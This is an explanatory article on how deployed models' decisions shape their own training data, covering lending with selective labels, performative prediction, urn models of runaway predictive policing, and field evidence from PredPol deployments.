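# When a Deployed Model's Decisions Shape Its Own Training Data: The Evidence and the Remedies

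## How can a model's decisions determine the data it later learns from?

Many organisations use machine-learning models, which are formulas fitted to records of past cases and used to predict new ones, to make routine decisions. A bank, for example, might use a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan from their income, credit history and a few other facts, then lend to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff. A year or two later, the bank knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. When it retrains the model, which means fitting it again on data gathered since deployment, it has repayment data only for the applicants it approved.

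In a data feedback loop, a model's decisions determine which data are recorded, and those data train the next version of the model. Outcomes known only for the cases a decision-maker chose are called selective labels. They also occur outside banking. An employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so the record lacks the outcome that risk-assessment tools try to predict. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in laboratory testing, child welfare, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and social media moderation.

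### Routes from decision to record

The bank's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A decision can also determine where people look for events. Police officers record the offences they come across where they patrol, and tax auditors find errors in the returns they open. Areas and returns that get less scrutiny have fewer recorded events, but may still have some, because residents also phone the police.

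Rankings affect the data by steering what people do. A video platform puts a clip at the top of the page, visitors click on it because it is there, and the clicks go into the log. A decision can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a risky-looking applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In medicine, a prediction can make the predicted outcome either less or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, which keeps them out of hospital, and a prediction of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

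Some of these routes make a loop harder to detect than others. A bank can at least count the applicants it refused. But when a model has steered behaviour or changed outcomes, no records are visibly missing, so the data looks ordinary even though the model has already altered what it describes.

The standard classification comes from Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They drew automated decision-making as a chain of blocks, as control engineers do, and defined five classes of feedback loop by which block the final decision feeds back into. They checked the classification against 24 papers.

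| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be judged | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its new training data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements the model uses | A borrower repays an approved loan and the credit score rises |
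| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A hiring model gets performance data only for the people hired |
| Outcome | The result before anyone records it | A higher interest rate raises the chance of default |

In this scheme, loans and patrols both fall under the ML model loop, while steering is spread over several classes. A single application can contain all five classes, as they say lending does. The scheme also covers more than the data feedback loop defined above. A decision that changes a borrower's credit score affects the next decision about that borrower even if nobody retrains the model, but it becomes a data feedback loop only when the altered records are used for retraining. If every new case joins the training data regardless of the decision, there is no ML model loop, however often the organisation retrains the model.

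A loop can cause harm or correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users. In one run, users who received no recommendation could leave, and their replacements resembled the users who remained. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interests, and the feature loop steadily corrected the error because each recommendation brought in new, accurate information about what those users liked.

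### Historical bias is a different problem

Data can be skewed before any model is trained on them. If a bank's loan officers spent decades turning away people from one district, the first model trained on the bank's files will inherit that bias. This historical bias appears in full even if the bank never updates the model, whereas a feedback loop appears only across successive versions. A recital of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, distinguishes biases inherent in historical data from the case in which outputs influence inputs for future operations.

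Cleaning the starting data addresses the bias inherited from it but does not stop the feedback loop, which can begin without any initial bias. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simplified policing model in which every recorded crime is real.

Someone whom lenders refuse for years may become a worse credit risk because of the refusals, and later data will record this accurately. Pagan and colleagues class this as a feedback loop that produces historical bias. Data can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the ageing of a hospital's population, an example Fybish and Susnjak mention. Declining accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence of a loop.

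### Performative prediction and stable points

The general theory of models that move their own data is called performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, date the field to the 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, though economists had argued since the 1920s over whether a published forecast can come true. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a model and $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying it. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average error, or loss $\ell$, on the data that the previous version produced. It stops moving when it reaches a stable point, a model that is the best fit to the data it generates itself:

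$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $z$ is a single case with its outcome. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a change in the model shifts the data only a little. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

A stable model can still be wrong, because stability means only that the data produced under that model give no reason to change it. For this reason, the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers. Another model might do far better if deployed, but the existing data do not show this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains a toy case in which retraining settles on the available model with the highest error after deployment.

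### Runaway loops, persistent gaps and self-limiting loops

In a runaway loop, each round of retraining pushes decisions further from the truth in the same direction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple equation for retraining, in which the next prediction equals a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the model plus a multiple of the current prediction. Suppose a clip would draw 2 hours of viewing a day on its merits, and prominent placement adds 1.5 hours for every hour the platform predicts. If the platform first predicts 10 hours, visitors watch 2 + 15 = 17 hours. The retrained model then predicts 17, and the next two rounds give 27.5 and 43.25. If placement added only half an hour per predicted hour, the predictions would instead fall from 10 to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, approaching a stable point of 4, which is still twice what the clip would draw on its merits.

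Real feedback loops eventually reach a limit. There are only so many hours in a day, and a police force can at most send every patrol to the same district. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) say the danger arises when people use a model's predictions heavily and follow them closely.

Hardt's conclusion is more hopeful than the arithmetic suggests. If the platform adds a large enough penalty on large predictions when it retrains, the predictions converge however strong the model's influence is. With a penalty weight of 3, the prediction for the clip above settles at 0.8 hours. That amount is wrong, but if placement affects every clip equally strongly, each prediction ends up as the same multiple of the clip's merits, so the ranking is right. The proof assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data with its outcome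 attached, which may be roughly true for rankings but is false for a bank with a hard cutoff.

The bank's usual problem is a persistent gap, a feedback loop in which the model's error stays the same size because the bank gets no repayment data on the applicants it rejects. Suppose 1,000 people apply in each round, 600 with long credit histories and 400 with short ones, and 90% of each group would repay. The first model correctly predicts 90% for the long histories but predicts 70% for the short ones, and the bank's cutoff is 80%. In round one, the bank lends to the 600 applicants with long histories, and 540 repay. Retraining on these loans confirms the 90% estimate but provides no data to correct the 70% estimate, so the same thing happens in rounds two and three. The bank now has 1,800 loan records, none from applicants with short histories, and has rejected 1,200 people, 1,080 of whom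 would have repaid.

In that example the error stays the same, but retraining can also make an error grow, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove with a deliberately extreme case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Every applicant in it would repay, nine in ten are of one type, and the model has a single adjustable number that can favour the rarer type but never the common one. When the model is fitted to all applicants, the best value is zero, which treats the types alike. But if the lender starts from any value above zero, it accepts only the rarer type, sees them all repay, and on refitting raises the number to the highest value allowed. The retrained model is then as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, although lending has changed nobody's behaviour. The proof does not establish how often this happens. In their simulation of a lender over 400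 rounds, a method that reused data from earlier deployments did almost exactly as badly as one that used only the latest approved applicants, so adding more records from the same kind of cutoff did not close the gap.

In a self-limiting loop, acting on a prediction reduces the recorded outcome, so later versions of the model predict less of it. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would return to hospital without help, and that for each percentage point of predicted risk the hospital provides enough follow-up care to prevent half a point of readmissions. The first model predicts 30%, and with the resulting care only 15% return. The retrained model predicts 15%, so the hospital provides less care and 22.5% return. The third round gives 18.75%, and the rate approaches 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome. But a manager could mistake 20% for the patients' underlying risk and cut the programme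 that keeps readmissions below 30%. In a February 2026 preprint listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, Rodemann, Fischer and colleagues prove a general trade-off of this kind, in which the more a model affects its data, the less it can learn from them. They illustrate it with German labour-market records on the assignment of unemployed people to job training.

### What a documented loop must show

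It is easy to tell a story about a loop and much harder to document one. The evidence has to establish four links:

1. The model's decisions alter the record.
2. The altered record enters retraining.
3. The retrained model leans further the same way, or stays blind to the same cases. (For a self-limiting loop, the equivalent is a later version that predicts less of the outcome than untreated cases would show.)
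4. Someone has measured the resulting error against data that the model did not select.

In lending, a model's decisions necessarily affect what is recorded. In policing, the effect has to be measured, because an extra patrol might record more crime or deter it. Published accounts often lack evidence that the model was retrained on the resulting records, since outsiders seldom know what a company trains on, and some deployed models are never updated. Determining how retraining changes a model's behavior requires comparing at least two versions of it.

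The error measurement is the hardest of the four links to establish, because a model in a loop tends to look accurate on its own records. The bank in the example above predicted that 90% of its borrowers would repay, and 90% did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on real credit models which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate accuracy for all applicants. In Veprikov and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the measured errors in a reinforcing loop shrink towards zero because the data increasingly consist of the model's own earlier predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that actively shape their data, yet no efficient test can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. A model can therefore score well on selected data in every kind of loop described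 here. The following sections report which of the four links each study established.

Data that the model did not select usually has to be collected deliberately. Valdrighi and colleagues needed such data for their own remedy, which bounds the likely repayment of refused applicants by comparing them with similar approved ones. The method depends on how quickly repayment chances change from one applicant to the next, and a lender with a fixed cutoff cannot estimate that from approved loans alone. One of their experiments estimates it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

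Accepting people at random is a simple form of exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option the model does not rate best in order to learn from the result. The propensity is the probability with which a system chose the action it took. If a bank randomly approves one in twenty applicants below its cutoff, each of those approvals has a propensity of 5%. Counterfactual logging means recording every decision with its propensity, so that analysts can later use the log to estimate how a different decision rule would have done. A holdout population is a group of people or cases whose outcomes an organisation keeps free of the model's influence. For the hospital, this would be a group of patients whose follow-up care does not depend on the prediction.

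## Why does a policing model that learns from its own patrols go wrong in simulation?

Several companies sell software that forecasts where crime will happen, so police can send patrols there. What the patrols find is then used to make the next forecast. The best-known simulations of this loop copy the method of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors and one of the few to publish how its forecasts work.

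### How PredPol scores a map square

The formula comes from Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. They cut the map into squares 150 metres wide and borrowed a model from earthquake research. Each square has a steady background rate of crime, and each incident raises the chance of another soon afterwards, like an aftershock. The predicted rate for square $n$ at time $t$ is

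$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate and $t_n^i$ is the time of the $i$-th past incident there. The sum adds up the effects of these incidents. Each incident sets off $\theta$ further incidents on average, and its effect fades at rate $\omega$.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, with $\theta$ at 0.2 and $\omega$ at 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018, which nearly doubles the score. After ten days it adds only 0.007, though it also counts towards the background rate for a year. In Mohler and colleagues' Los Angeles trial, the software refitted these numbers at 4 a.m. every day on the previous 365 days of records, and officers got a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares.

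The formula has no term for patrols, so a square with ten recorded incidents gets the same score whether officers drove through it every hour or never went there. This omission may do limited harm for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trial, because victims can report them. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so the records depend far more on where officers look.

### Oakland's drug records

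Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug crime for their simulation of Oakland, California, partly because police records are not the only source of information about it. They built a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each area. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, so the number of users followed population density. Police, however, had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, than in places outside them.

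Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have flagged. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. This first result reflects historical bias and involves no feedback.

The feedback loop appears only in Lum and Isaac's second run, in which they raised the number of crimes observed in a square by 20% whenever the algorithm flagged it and fed the extra incidents into later forecasts. Compared with a run on the original data, the predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the run shows how the algorithm responds if patrols add records, but it provides no evidence on whether real patrols do.

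The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, pointed out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The company has also said that it does not forecast drug crime. Lum answers this and other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, so they resembled PredPol's usual inputs more than critics supposed. The comparison assumes that people commit drug offences near home, which Lum defends by noting that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing. Her best reply is that the second run needs no estimate of true drug use. Even if the first day's records were perfectly representative, the extra incidents found in flagged squares would make the data unrepresentative. This reasoning is valid, so the remaining question is how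 many extra incidents a patrol finds.

### Two areas and one patrol

Ensign and colleagues simplified the problem enough to prove results about it. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area of that colour, and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too. An area with 60% of the recorded incidents therefore has a 60% chance of getting the next patrol.

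When two areas have identical crime rates, the long-run share of patrols in area A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1. The starting numbers of balls alone determine the curve's shape, so the true crime rate has no influence on the outcome. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the share will nearly always end up within about three points of its starting value, 61.6%. If the officer had instead chosen an area each morning by tossing a fair coin, the areas' equal crime rates would have been visible in the records.

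If a patrol finds a crime slightly more often in area B (11% of the time) than in area A (10%), dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them to B. In the urn model, B's share instead tends to 100% with probability one, whatever the starting numbers.

Ensign and colleagues started an urn simulation with the actual counts of past drug incidents in the two Oakland areas with the most records, 609 and 379. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates, 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.82 in the second. At those rates, the first area should receive 56.7% of patrols. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited window of past data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the runs converged on sending every patrol to the first area.

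### How long does the extreme take?

A theorem about the long run can be true and still have little to do with any police force, so the speed matters. Leave out forgetting for the moment, and write $A$ and $B$ for the two counts and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ for the crime rates. The officer visits the first area with probability $A/(A+B)$ and finds $\lambda_A$ incidents per visit on average. The average daily gains are therefore

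$$\Delta A = \lambda_A \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad \Delta B = \lambda_B \frac{B}{A+B}$$

Divide each gain by its own count and the shared denominator cancels when the two are compared. In percentage terms, $A$ grows $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ times as fast as $B$. It follows that

$$A \propto B^{\,\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$$

In the Oakland example the exponent is about 1.31, so the first count grows by 1.31% whenever the second grows by 1%. With rates of 10% and 11%, the larger count grows as the smaller one to the power 1.1, so it pulls ahead very slowly.

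Suppose the 10% and 11% areas start with 100 recorded incidents each and get one patrol a day between them. On the average path, the 11% area's share of patrols reaches 60% after about 370 years and 90% after about 88 billion years. With 100 patrols a day, it would reach 60% in under four years but would still take hundreds of millions of years to reach 90%.

The Oakland rates are further apart, so the drift is faster but still slow. If each visit adds the area's daily rate to the records, the first area's share rises from 61.6% to about 70% after 1,000 days and reaches 90% after about 770 years.

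May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, proved the power law while studying clinical trials that use the same urn deliberately. The colour drawn decides which of two treatments the next patient gets, and a good response adds balls of that colour, so more and more patients receive the better treatment. Their result also gives how fast the weaker option's share shrinks. For rates of 10% and 11%, the number of draws has to grow about 2,000-fold to halve it.

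Forgetting old records makes the drift much faster. If they expire as fast as new ones arrive, the total stays roughly constant, and each day's finds shift the balance by about as much as the previous day's did. The ratio of the two counts then grows exponentially with time, rather than as a small power of time. With the Oakland numbers and 1% of records expiring each day, the average path reaches 90% after about 800 days and 94% after 1,000. Ensign and colleagues write that their results without forgetting were similar. By this arithmetic, the drift without forgetting goes in the same direction but much more slowly.

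Forgetting can also leave one area permanently unpatrolled. Once an area's last record has expired, the urn has no balls of that colour left to draw, so the officer never goes back. This can happen to either area by bad luck. With rates of 10% and 11% and 1% daily forgetting, the urn would hold only about ten or eleven balls at a time, and a short run of patrols that found no crime could eliminate the area with more crime.

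The urn model understates the problem in one respect, because it divides patrols in proportion to the records, while PredPol's map shows only the top 20 squares. If an officer always goes to whichever area has more records, only patrols create records, and no records expire, then the area that leads on the first day leads forever, even if the other has ten times as much crime. This is the same lock-in as in the bank example with a hard cutoff, and it starts on the first day rather than after 88 billion years.

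So the theorem alone is weak evidence about any actual deployment. A short memory or a hard cutoff leads to the same extreme faster, and PredPol, as Mohler and colleagues describe it, has both. PredPol also has a supply of incidents that does not depend on patrols, which the urn so far lacks.

### What residents' reports change

Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents phone in. Only discovered incidents depend on where the model sends officers. In a second version of the urn, reports arrive from both areas every day, and the modeller chooses how much weight to give each kind of incident.

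Take equal weights and the Oakland rates, and write $x$ for the long-run share of patrols in the first area. The first area's reports count at half weight every day, and its discoveries count at half weight on the days when the officer is there. The share stops moving when new records arrive in the same proportion as the records already in the urn:

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{3.69\,(0.5 + 0.5x)}{2.82\,\bigl(0.5 + 0.5(1-x)\bigr)}$$

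The solution is $x \approx 0.599$, so the first area gets about 60% of patrols instead of 100%. The correct share is 56.7%, and few police chiefs would notice an error of three percentage points.

Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much the result depends on the reports. The middle column pairs the busiest area in Oakland with one that Ensign and colleagues picked at random, which had only 7 past incidents and an estimated rate of 2.36 a day.

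| Weight on residents' reports | Two busiest Oakland areas | Busiest and random Oakland area | Areas with rates of 11% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Each figure is the long-run share of patrols going to the area with more crime. Any steady flow of accurate reports keeps the feedback loop from running away, so this share settles at a stable value. The more weight the reports get, the closer that value is to the area's true share of crime.

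In the middle column, the starting counts of 609 and 7 give the busiest area 98.9% of the records, although it should get only 61.0% of the patrols. Feedback from patrols can add little to an error that large, but it keeps the model from ever correcting it. With reports at half weight, that area's share would fall from 98.9% to 65.9%, because calls from the neglected area would gradually outnumber the old skewed records.

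Despite these figures, Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol's own algorithm still seemed open to runaway feedback when they ran it on the two areas, even with a large number of reported incidents. They also stress that their assumption is generous, because it means residents report crime at exactly the true rate, regardless of police presence. That is hard to believe for drug use, the crime in their data.

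### Throwing away records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. The force should keep each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other area. For example, if 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, then 90% of discovered incidents will come from A even when the two areas have equal crime rates. The force should therefore discard 90% of A's discovered incidents and 10% of B's.

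Suppose 900 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and each has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The officers find about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. After filtering, about 9 remain from each, so the records correctly show equal crime rates in the two areas. More generally, if $x$ is the share of patrols in A, the average number of kept incidents per patrol is $x\lambda_A(1-x)$ for A and $(1-x)\lambda_B x$ for B. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so their ratio is $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ however the patrols are divided between the areas.

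When the data also include residents' reports, the filter applies only to incidents that patrols discover. Reports from the area that had no patrol that day count at full weight, to make up for the incidents a patrol would have discovered there.

With the filter, the simulated urns appeared to converge to the correct shares, with and without reports. Those shares were 56.7% for the two busiest areas and 61.0% for the busiest area paired with the random one. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs, training the algorithm on the previous 180 days of data. The forecasts stayed near the right share with the filter, though they were still noisy, whereas without it they varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

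Some of that noise comes from the method itself, because it discards records (82 of the 100 in the example above). The force could instead keep them all and give each record a weight that falls as patrols rise. This is a standard technique in survey statistics, which the later section on logged probabilities covers. Either way, the force has to know how likely a patrol was in each area, and that probability must never be zero, because neither method can recover incidents from a place nobody patrolled.

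The clinical trials suggest why the fix can be so simple. May and Flournoy prove that the average response per patient to each treatment still converges to the true value, even though nearly all patients end up on one treatment. The urn model misestimates crime because it compares total incidents rather than incidents per patrol. A police force that logged its patrols could calculate that rate.

All of this assumes that an hour of patrolling turns up incidents in proportion to how many there are, which Ensign and colleagues call one of their most crucial assumptions. Suppose two areas have equal drug use, but people use drugs on the street in one and at home in the other. If officers find twice as many incidents per patrol in the first area, the repaired model ends up sending two-thirds of patrols there, and the filter does not correct this. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols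 prevent crime, the records from a well-patrolled area will understate its underlying risk. The next section covers evidence from field trials on whether they do.

### When residents in some areas don't call

If patrol data cause the problem, a force could train its model only on calls from the public. The bottom row of the table shows this case for the urn, and the answer is exactly right. Vendors have defended themselves with a similar argument. PredPol, for example, has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences.

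Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested that argument on a simulated Bogotá. The city suits this test because its chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

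The researchers generated six years of artificial crime that matched each district's population and victimisation rate, then deleted incidents at random until each district had its surveyed reporting rate. They fitted a PredPol-style model to the reported crimes alone. Each day for 189 days, the model picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares with the highest predicted crime. Because the researchers knew about all the artificial crimes, they could compare these picks with the true top 50.

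The model predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where only 13% of victims report crimes, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% do. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simple moving average of past crime counts did about as badly, so the aftershock formula is not the cause. The errors also did not simply track wealth, since Usaquén is among the richest districts.

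An obvious correction is to divide each district's predictions by its reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates, which a real police force would not have. The number of hot spots per district came out about right, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because the scaling raises the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor, regardless of how much crime went unreported in each. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* addresses the problem earlier, when the model is fitted.

 

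This 2025 paper estimates the crime model directly from incomplete records. It demonstrates the method on a similar simulation of Bogotá, which also uses district reporting rates from the chamber of commerce survey.

The Bogotá simulation has no feedback loop, because its artificial patrols neither find crimes nor prevent them. It still shows that training on residents' reports alone can misdirect patrols. If the urn model uses the reporting rates of Kennedy and Usaquén, assumes equal crime in both, and is trained only on reports, Kennedy gets 68% of the patrols. The repair would not help, since it filters only what officers discover and leaves residents' reports unadjusted.

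### Simulations closer to a real city

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct test of whether feedback alone can create hot spots. In 2022, Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crime at random and let PredPol's algorithm send patrols to the ten top-ranked regions. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none appeared when they removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues reasonably caution that a force with only enough officers for ten regions will concentrate its patrols somewhere under any ranking.

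Their simulation used Baltimore's crime records from 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, and in half of the eight settings residents also reported 40% of crimes. They used either one month or one year of records to compare PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older practice that smooths past crimes into a density map.

Over 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and spread patrols most evenly across neighbourhoods in six. But its patrols grew more uneven over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. The gap between the two maps fits the urn model, in which a longer memory slows the drift. The drift was less steady than in the urn model, because shifts in where crime occurred sometimes made patrols temporarily more even.

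The direction of the racial skew depended on which crime records PredPol used. Its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all recorded crime. The second result is the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found with Oakland's drug records. Semsar and colleagues treat Baltimore's records as a complete list of its crimes and give every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so their simulation cannot show how either pattern compares with crime the police never learned about.

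## Has the policing loop been observed in real police forces?

In the simulations, researchers decided how many incidents a patrol would find and usually assumed that it prevented none. A real patrol can add records by stopping cars, but it can also reduce them by deterring crimes such as burglary. Only field data can show which effect is larger.

### A city where the map changed

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the most detailed field evidence. It studies an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where the police force asked officers to patrol PredPol's boxes, squares 500 feet wide, when they were free between calls. Each district had 24 boxes per shift.

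Until 20 November 2019, the software chose the day shift's boxes from records of aggravated assaults, robberies, car break-ins, vehicle thefts and calls about shots fired. The force then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the map. The official in charge told Jabri that the timing was random. Officers had little reason to notice the change, because the map kept its old label. The software continued to compute the old boxes, but officers no longer received them.

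This gave Jabri a comparison group. Boxes on the old list had the same kind of predicted risk before and after the change, but afterwards officers received only those that were also on the new list. Jabri compared recorded crime in the two periods, adjusting for each box's usual crime level, recent crimes and district, the date, and any overlap with the new list.

Putting a box on the officers' map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 box-shifts (one box during one shift), compared with an average of 9.3 in PredPol boxes. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 6. When Jabri included the eight surrounding squares, the reduction was 4.8 per 1,000, so crime did not appear to move to the next block.

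Calls about shots fired also rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 box-shifts, an increase as large as the average for PredPol boxes. Residents may be more willing to report gunfire when police are nearby, or officers may hear it themselves. Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8, compared with an average of 1.7, but this evidence is weaker and the increase could be due to chance.

The force did not track its cars, so Jabri could measure only the effect of being on the map. The extra shots-fired calls are the main sign that officers followed the map. Another limitation is that the study compares boxes from late spring to autumn with boxes from winter. Adjusting for district and date barely changed the result, but this adjustment would miss a seasonal pattern found only in the highest-crime squares.

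As a check, Jabri used only data from before the change and compared squares that narrowly made the top 24 with squares that narrowly missed it. This gave a larger reduction, 5 per 1,000. PredPol's scores were not available, so Jabri trained a neural network to estimate them. The network classified 92% of squares correctly, but the stated margin of error doesn't account for its mistakes. The check is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

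The effects on arrests differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell by about 82% in the boxes, compared with 8% for Black people. This difference was only suggestive within the boxes, but it was statistically significant once Jabri included the surrounding squares. The patrols disproportionately increased arrests of Black people in traffic incidents. Arrests for serious property crime showed no clear racial difference.

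### Why the crime type sets the direction

Jabri's estimates imply that the same patrol can raise or lower a box's next score, depending on which records the force feeds to the model.

| Record | Change per 1,000 box-shifts | Used by this force's model? | Effect on the next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | About −3 | Yes | Lowers it |
| Shots-fired calls | +0.5 to +0.6 | Yes | Raises it |
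| Traffic incidents | +0.8 (weak evidence) | No | Would raise it |

If the model counts every record equally, the fall in serious crime outweighs the rise in shots-fired calls, so the loop limits itself. The patrols prevent some crime, the box's score falls, and officers may leave a place that was quieter only because they were there. A model trained on traffic stops would instead keep sending officers back, because each visit would add stops to the data and raise the box's score.

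Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation assumed that patrols raise observed crime by 20%. In Jabri's city, patrols instead lowered observed serious crime. The 20% figure may be too low for traffic incidents, where the estimated increase is nearly half the average. The Oakland simulation used drug crime, which, like traffic offences, officers usually have to go looking for. Jabri did not estimate the effect of patrols on drug records, so the estimate that matters most for the Oakland argument is still missing.

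The changes are also small for any one square, so any drift from these patrols would probably be slow. A square that was on the map for every day shift of a year would lose about one serious-crime record and gain about a fifth of a shots-fired call. Most squares appear much less often, and nearly half of those on the old list were there for fewer than six day shifts in more than nine months.

### The Los Angeles trial

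Mohler and colleagues ran their trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm independently drew maps with 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked identical apart from the locations, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's, excluding days when the analyst was absent.

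The algorithm was better than the analysts at finding crime. Its boxes contained 4.2% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes. It is much less clear whether the algorithm was better at preventing crime.

Mohler and colleagues estimated how much crime the patrols prevented by comparing each day's crime with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction. The estimate for analyst days was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. But the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased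 Arrests?* that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

Patrol time is also a poor basis for measuring prevention, because nobody assigned it at random. Officers visited the boxes when they had no calls to answer, so a quiet day would have both less crime and more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing. The choice between the two maps was random, so only that comparison is fair, and its raw counts differ little. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days.

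Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm changed who the police arrested. Across the divisions, the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analysts' map. Total arrests hardly changed either. But inside the boxes, there were 326 arrests with the algorithm's map and 169 with the analysts', adjusted for the unequal numbers of days.

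They attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This explanation is reasonable, but if patrols themselves add to recorded crime, dividing arrests by recorded crime hides part of the patrols' effect.

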